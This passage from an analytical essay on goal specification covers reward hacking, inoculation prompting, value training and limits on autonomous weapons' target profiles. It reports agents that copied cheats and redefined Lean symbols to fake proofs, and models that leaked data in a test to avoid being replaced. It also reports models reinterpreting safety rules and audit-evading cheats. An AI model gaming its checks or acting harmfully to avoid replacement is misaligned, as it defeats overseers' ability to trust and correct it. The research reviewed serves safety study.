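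Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the set-up, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest work could not pass, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work, where most tests are sound.

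Vaid didn't retrain the models, so none of these agents learned anything permanent. Training on accepted cheats could have wider effects. In 2025 Anthropic found that models that learned to game its coding tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, follows up that result outside Anthropic's training system and reports some of the same effect.

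### Where the check matches the goal

Training on an automatic check works well when passing the check is almost the same as achieving the goal. Formal proof is the clearest example. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Making a proof longer or more confident doesn't help it pass, and a single false step makes it fail.

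Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by having it attempt millions of problems in Lean and rewarding it for proofs that the checker accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the competition's hardest. Models have since become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's latest model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

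Unlike a software test, a proof covers every case. A test of a sorting program might try ten lists, and a program could cheat by storing the ten answers. A proof that the program sorts every possible list rules this out. But someone has to state formally what the program should do, and nobody has a formal definition of code that a maintainer would find readable.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement as Lean interprets it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that exploited this limit. Their grading software blocked four Lean commands, but an agent could still redefine the symbols in a theorem, turning an unproven conjecture into a trivially true statement without altering its text. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof where other agents would look for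 good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

The flaw was in the rules around the checker, and a grader that fixed the meaning of the symbols beforehand would have prevented this trick. A person still has to confirm that each formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but only once per problem, however many proofs the agents submit.

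## Specifying the purpose behind the features

A profile can fail because it was wrong from the start, because the world changed or because an optimiser found its weak points, so no single remedy suits every case. Some remedies are meant to convey the goal itself to the agent, while others keep the profile and limit the damage it can do.

### Reading the features as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with a weight for each type of ground, but thinks only of dirt and grass. The robot later comes to lava, which the reward doesn't penalize, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives in.

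The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, judged by their true goal, in the environment they have in mind. Let *w* be a possible set of true weights and *v* the weights Alice wrote. Then:

Pr(*v* | *w*) is proportional to exp(*β* × *w*·*φ*)

Here *φ* lists how much of each type of ground the robot crosses, on average, when it follows Alice's reward in that environment. Multiplying each amount by its weight in *w* and adding the results gives *w*·*φ*, the robot's score under the possible true goal. A larger *β* means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal:

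Pr(*w* | *v*) is proportional to Pr(*w*) × exp(*β* × *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

Pr(*w*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot saw Alice's reward, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. A goal therefore becomes more probable if Alice's reward serves it better than most of the alternatives would have.

Alice's imagined environment has no lava, so the robot would cross none whichever reward she wrote. The weight on lava therefore changes neither the exponential nor *Z*(*w*). If the robot's initial beliefs about lava didn't depend on the other weights, they stay the same. The robot has learned that Alice prefers dirt to grass, but nothing about what she thinks of lava.

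That uncertainty won't keep the robot out of the lava unless the robot is also cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route crosses three squares of lava and the detour loses six points because it takes longer. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| How the robot judges a route | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
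| By Alice's reward, taken literally | 0 | −6 | Direct route |
| By the average over possible goals | 0 | −6 | Direct route |
| By the worst possible goal | −30 | −6 | Detour |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, and their simulated robot goes round the lava. With the same caution, it would go round a harmless new surface, such as paving.

This remedy suits a profile that fitted well in the designer's tests but is then applied to something they didn't cover. Article 36's imagined engineers are in Alice's position because they test an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles. A weapon that took account of what they had tested could infer that they might mean armoured vehicles rather than engines in general. It could then avoid firing on a delivery van, provided its sensors could distinguish the van from an armoured vehicle.

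The method helps much less when the profile was wrong from the start. Landmine designers choose a 10 kg trigger for places where villagers also walk. If a machine assumed that this choice worked well in those places, it would infer that the designers didn't mind killing villagers. Lowering *β* would make it less sure of this, but also less sure of everything else the designers had specified.

The calculation is hard too, because *Z*(*w*) requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimate it from a sample. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the central assumption and notes that the possible true goals needn't take the same form as the rewards a designer can write. The robot still needs an initial probability for each goal, and it can never infer a goal whose initial probability is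 zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all are, since the speaker could easily have said "all". Subordinates infer a commander's intent in much the same way. Language models have learned a great deal about how people talk, so developers can also try telling them the purpose directly.

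### Giving reasons as well as rules

In 2026, two leading AI companies gave purposes more weight in their published descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic's earlier constitution for its Claude models was a list of separate principles. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It also tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement for now, in case training has given it flawed values. Anthropic therefore gives the model reasons but does not rely on it having understood them.

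OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The Model Spec treats instructions as usually the best sign of what people value, which is close to treating a stated reward as evidence of the intended goal.

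Experimental evidence suggests that the reasons a model is given can change what it learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents about how an AI should behave. The first copy's documents explained a taste for certain cheeses as a matter of valuing affordability, while the second's explained the same taste as a fondness for American culture. Both copies then learned from identical conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

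They also tried the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The table shows how often two models did harm.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
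| Documents explaining the principles, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With enough examples, however, training on written-out reasoning alone caught up on Qwen3-32B. Both methods then came close to zero on this test, so it was too easy to show any remaining difference between them.

Li and colleagues also compared a document of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that added the reasons for each rule and one that added more detailed subrules. Both worked better than the bare rules. Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. The other model's rate was only 6% with bare rules, so there was less room for improvement.

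Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar results from Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant passed up a chance to do something unethical. The conversations closely resembled the test, yet the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

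Another set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, did as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size. But this result depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reasons.

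### When the examples contradict the reasons

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason for scepticism. The researchers trained models to choose which ship to send on a trading run. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All then learned from 8,192 example decisions. In one version, the charter and profit always favoured the same ship. In the other, 164 of the examples (2%) contradicted what the model had read. The researchers then tested the models on decisions where the two motives conflicted.

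| What the documents taught | Examples that contradicted it | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | None | 90% |
| Follow the charter | 2% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | None | 92% |
| Maximise profit | 2% | 46% |

It may be reasonable for 2% of the examples to have so much influence. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so all the examples that could distinguish between the motives went against the documents. But this would still be a problem for developers, because more than 2% of their scores are probably wrong in a consistent way, such as favoring long answers. These mistakes could override a stated purpose even if most of the scores were sound.

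The documents also did little for rules that the examples never demonstrated. Models that had read the charter followed one such rule 53% of the time and another 37% of the time, compared with 19% and 26% for models that hadn't. The benefit shrank further when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of these two rules with descriptions.

The type of training also mattered. In one model, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on example answers, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning, in which the model receives scores for its own answers. Some models that reasoned before answering discussed the charter, even quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable ship.

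Baines and colleagues based their methods on public descriptions, and AI companies may have better ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Still, the results suggest that developers can't rely on a written purpose to counteract examples or scores that consistently favor a different goal.

### Naming the flaw in the score

Sometimes a developer knows what is wrong with a score but lacks the resources to fix it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions to match the flawed score. They trained a model on programs that cheated by storing the answer to a visible test, and added to each problem an instruction to write code that works only on that test. After training, they removed the instruction. The model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same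 programs without the instruction.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains this as explaining away. Training pushes a model to produce a type of answer more often only to the extent that it doesn't already do so. If *q* is the share of such answers in the training data and *π* is the share the model would produce anyway under the instructions it sees, the remaining push is proportional to:

log(*q* / *π*)

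Suppose 80% of the programs in the training data cheat, and the model would normally cheat 5% of the time. Training then has to make cheating 16 times as common. If the instruction to cheat already raises the rate to 70%, training has to raise it by only about a seventh, which puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general.

This fits the finding that instructions which provoked the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But it can't be the whole explanation, because before training one model ignored every instruction to cheat, and several of those instructions still protected it.

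The method also works for misleading features. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive, and tested it on reviews where that pattern was reversed. Telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Naming an unrelated feature worked much worse, so the developer has to know which feature is misleading. The wording can also matter a great deal. Asking a model to "behave as if" a user's answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but "respond as if" was far less effective.

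The model may also learn to misbehave only in response to a trigger. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports that unwanted traits occasionally appeared in normal use. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested such methods with reinforcement learning and found that misbehaviour came to depend partly on the format of the request. Adding ordinary instructions to the test questions weakened the protection.

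These experiments may bear on Anthropic's 2025 finding that models that had learned to game coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. If a model learns from a rewarded cheat that cheating is acceptable, an instruction that permits the cheat might change what it learns. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries a related idea. It labels each training example with how someone evaluated it, so that the model can learn what a stricter evaluation would favour. So far its evidence comes from two deliberately small experiments.

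### Many requirements in place of one score

A developer who can't capture a goal in one measure may be able to write many partial measures. *Alignment via Generalization* represents each requirement as an error measure, a set of situations and a maximum acceptable error. The system tries to meet as many requirements as possible and gains nothing by reducing an error further once it is within the maximum.

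Average error can fall even when performance in rare situations gets much worse. In an invented example, a self-driving car meets a hazard in one of every 10,000 moments. An update reduces its error from 1 to 0.99 in ordinary moments but raises it from 1 to 50 in hazards. The average error falls from 1 to about 0.995, so the update looks like an improvement. It would fail a separate requirement for hazards, however well the car drove in ordinary moments.

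The maximum acceptable error also lets an optimiser stop once it is close enough to the target. In Neth's example, a system that maximised happiness drove beauty from 3 to 0. If it only had to raise happiness to 3.5, it could do so with spare resources and leave beauty at 3. But if it had to reach 4.2, beauty could be no higher than about 0.7. A developer who sets demanding requirements for every listed feature can therefore still ruin something the list omits.

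*Alignment via Generalization* also calculates how many fresh requirements, held back from training, are enough for a reliable test. It scores each failure by the square of the excess error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares the average score on the training requirements with the average on all requirements. To estimate the difference to within *ε*, with a probability *δ* of being wrong, a developer can draw:

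*N* = 8 ln(4/*δ*) / *ε*²

For an *ε* of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements, with about 70,000 test examples in total. If each requirement took the 40 hours that Cognition's maintainers spent on a coding problem, writing them all would take about 140,000 hours. Even then, 0.1 is a coarse margin, equivalent to failing one requirement in ten as badly as possible. But the guarantee holds for any system, however complicated.

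The guarantee also depends on drawing the fresh requirements at random from all the requirements that matter, including any nobody has thought of. The paper leaves open how to choose faithful requirements.

### Keeping the profile but limiting it

Arms-control proposals mostly accept that a weapon's profile will be imperfect and try to limit the consequences. Article 36 and the ICRC both want new international rules for weapons that select targets by sensor. Many of the limits they propose address particular ways a profile can fail.

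| Limit | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Commanders must understand what else matches the profile | The profile was wrong from the start |
| The profile may not change during use | The weapon applies a profile nobody approved |
| Users must limit the area and duration | The situation changes after activation |
| Users must limit the number of strikes | Errors accumulate |
| Users must keep the weapon away from civilians | Few of the possible matches are real targets |

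Limits on number and duration reduce how many mistakes a profile causes, but they don't make it more accurate. On the mined track, about 15 of every 16 explosions hit something other than a soldier. If the army had to stop after 16 explosions and decide whether to continue, it would make about 15 mistakes before the review instead of 300 over the season. Those 16 results would also be enough to show that something was badly wrong.

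Such limits have precedents. The ICRC notes that a 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions allows some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and attack a single object and can switch itself off. Article 36 admits that any fixed number is likely to be arbitrary and suggests a general duty to control the number of strikes instead.

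The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons whose effects their users can't predict. Article 36 argues for a ban on profiles of people too, partly because it considers it wrong in itself to reduce people to data points before killing them. If states reject that ban, Article 36 wants them to at least forbid profiles based on age, race or gender. It points out that the US reportedly counted military-age men killed in drone strikes as combatants, and asks what would stop a weapon from using the same test to choose targets.

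### Who verifies the actual target?

Military commanders must do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a lawful target. The ICRC holds that users of an autonomous weapon must assess all its possible strikes when they switch it on. Sari (2026) disagrees in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that the duty concerns the particular person or object under attack, which nobody knows at activation. Establishing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

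Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the weapon is about to hit that target. A person can decide beforehand which categories of target are lawful, but the weapon must perform at least some of the remaining steps. Sari therefore rejects the ICRC's view that machines may never make legal assessments, and argues that the treaty imposes duties on planners without requiring a person to perform every step.

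How worrying this is depends on the feature. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy circles over an area, looks for radar signals that match a stored library of hostile air defences, and dives at the source. The signal defines the category, so a match does much to verify the target. The SPICE-250 recognises targets by visual characteristics it has learned from data. If users let such a weapon search for its own targets, its reliability would depend on how well those characteristics corresponded to the legal category.

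Weighing a strike's military value against civilian harm is harder still, because this too requires knowing the actual target. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its data back for a person to judge, which is slow. It can make the judgement itself, which current systems can't do well. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects possible harm to civilians, which makes it less useful and requires a profile of civilians as well. The draft text before UN negotiators in June 2026 calls for an appropriate level of human judgement, but doesn't specify which of these tasks a person must perform.

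### Random audits

All these limits work better if the principal measures how often the profile is wrong by investigating randomly chosen matches, not only those that draw complaints. A small audit can reveal a serious problem, but a clean result is easy to overrate. If investigators check 100 matches and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The result also no longer applies once someone lowers the threshold or uses the profile elsewhere.

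AI developers can audit too, by having experts spend hours on a few outputs that a program has scored in seconds. Suppose that a cheat earns a model one extra point if nobody notices, that experts check 5% of its outputs, and that they recognise 80% of the cheats they check. They will catch 4% of all cheats, so cheating gains points on average unless the penalty is at least 24 points. But even a larger penalty would not affect the 20% of cheats that experts can't recognise, and training would tend to favour those. Developers therefore have a reason to use some audits only for measurement and leave the results out of training.

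### The case against specifying goals

A principal who replaces a profile with a stated goal loses an easy way to check the agent, and the charter experiment shows how hard checking can become. One model followed the charter 90% of the time and another followed it 13% of the time, but they gave similar answers when the researchers asked about it. Both knew the rules and claimed to prefer them to profit. An inspector could not have learned which model to trust from interviews alone, but could have found out by counting the ships each model chose.

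Stated goals also leave more to the agent's judgement, and an agent can misread them. The evidence on this risk is mixed. Bare rules led to more policy misuse than rules with reasons, so a short list of rules does not protect against creative interpretation. But a model that misunderstands a goal may apply it in many situations that a narrow rule would not cover. The two models, for example, extended their reasons for liking certain cheeses to art and politics.

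Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no written or learned encoding of human values can be enough by itself. Spizzirri gives three grounds:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, and the record looks the same.
- Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale. A system can keep several objectives separate, but when it acts it has to favour one over another.
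- A capable system changes the world its values were written for. "Transparency" might mean giving clear explanations, until a system learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

Spizzirri adds that each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, weighting conflicting values requires a moral basis for the weights, which data about choices can't supply. Spizzirri also thinks updating the encoding doesn't help, because every new version has the same problems.

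The third ground is the most useful as a warning, since it describes how even a carefully written purpose can go out of date. The second seems weaker than Spizzirri needs. Judges and parents also have to act when values conflict, and they lose something whichever way they decide, but people don't usually conclude that their values are bad. A system that acquired its values in some other way would face the same choices. Spizzirri leaves the alternative to later papers and accepts that current methods have great practical value, but argues that they have a ceiling, which matters most for very capable systems in unfamiliar situations. The argument has less force for a narrow task, such as finding hostile radars, where the principal can say fairly exactly what counts as success.

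### When a fixed rule is better

A fixed rule is clearly better when the feature is almost the same as the goal. A hostile radar's signal comes close to this, and so does a proof that a sound checker accepts. Building the purpose of the search into the Harpy would add little and give the designers one more thing to test.

Fixed rules also suit cases where one wrong exception would do far more harm than many wrong refusals. Suppose 10,000 people ask an AI system about a dangerous technique, and 10 of them intend harm. A firm rule refuses everyone, including 9,990 honest people. A system that uses its judgement refuses only 100 honest people but helps one of the ten who intend harm. The rule is better if helping that one person is worse than 9,890 extra needless refusals, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands but not for advice on picking locks. Anthropic's constitution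 takes roughly this approach, with firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases and judgement for most others.

A rule that forbids something is usually safer under optimisation than one that rewards something. A system told to leave its grading software alone can obey fully and gains nothing by doing more, whereas a system rewarded for long answers can always write a longer one. An optimiser may still find a way round a prohibition, as the mathematics agents did when they redefined symbols after their platform blocked four commands. The prohibition has to cover the whole route to the harm, which is easier when the system has no access to the grading software.

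Schauer's comparison between a rule's mistakes and those of free judgement depends on how reliable the agent doing the job is, and for a new AI system, nobody may have measured that. A principal can start with a narrow rule, record what the system would have done differently, and have people review a random sample of the disagreements. If the system is right much more often than the rule, the principal has grounds to give it more discretion in that kind of case.

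A published rule also tells outsiders what to avoid, which an official's private opinion of what counts as hostile behaviour does not.
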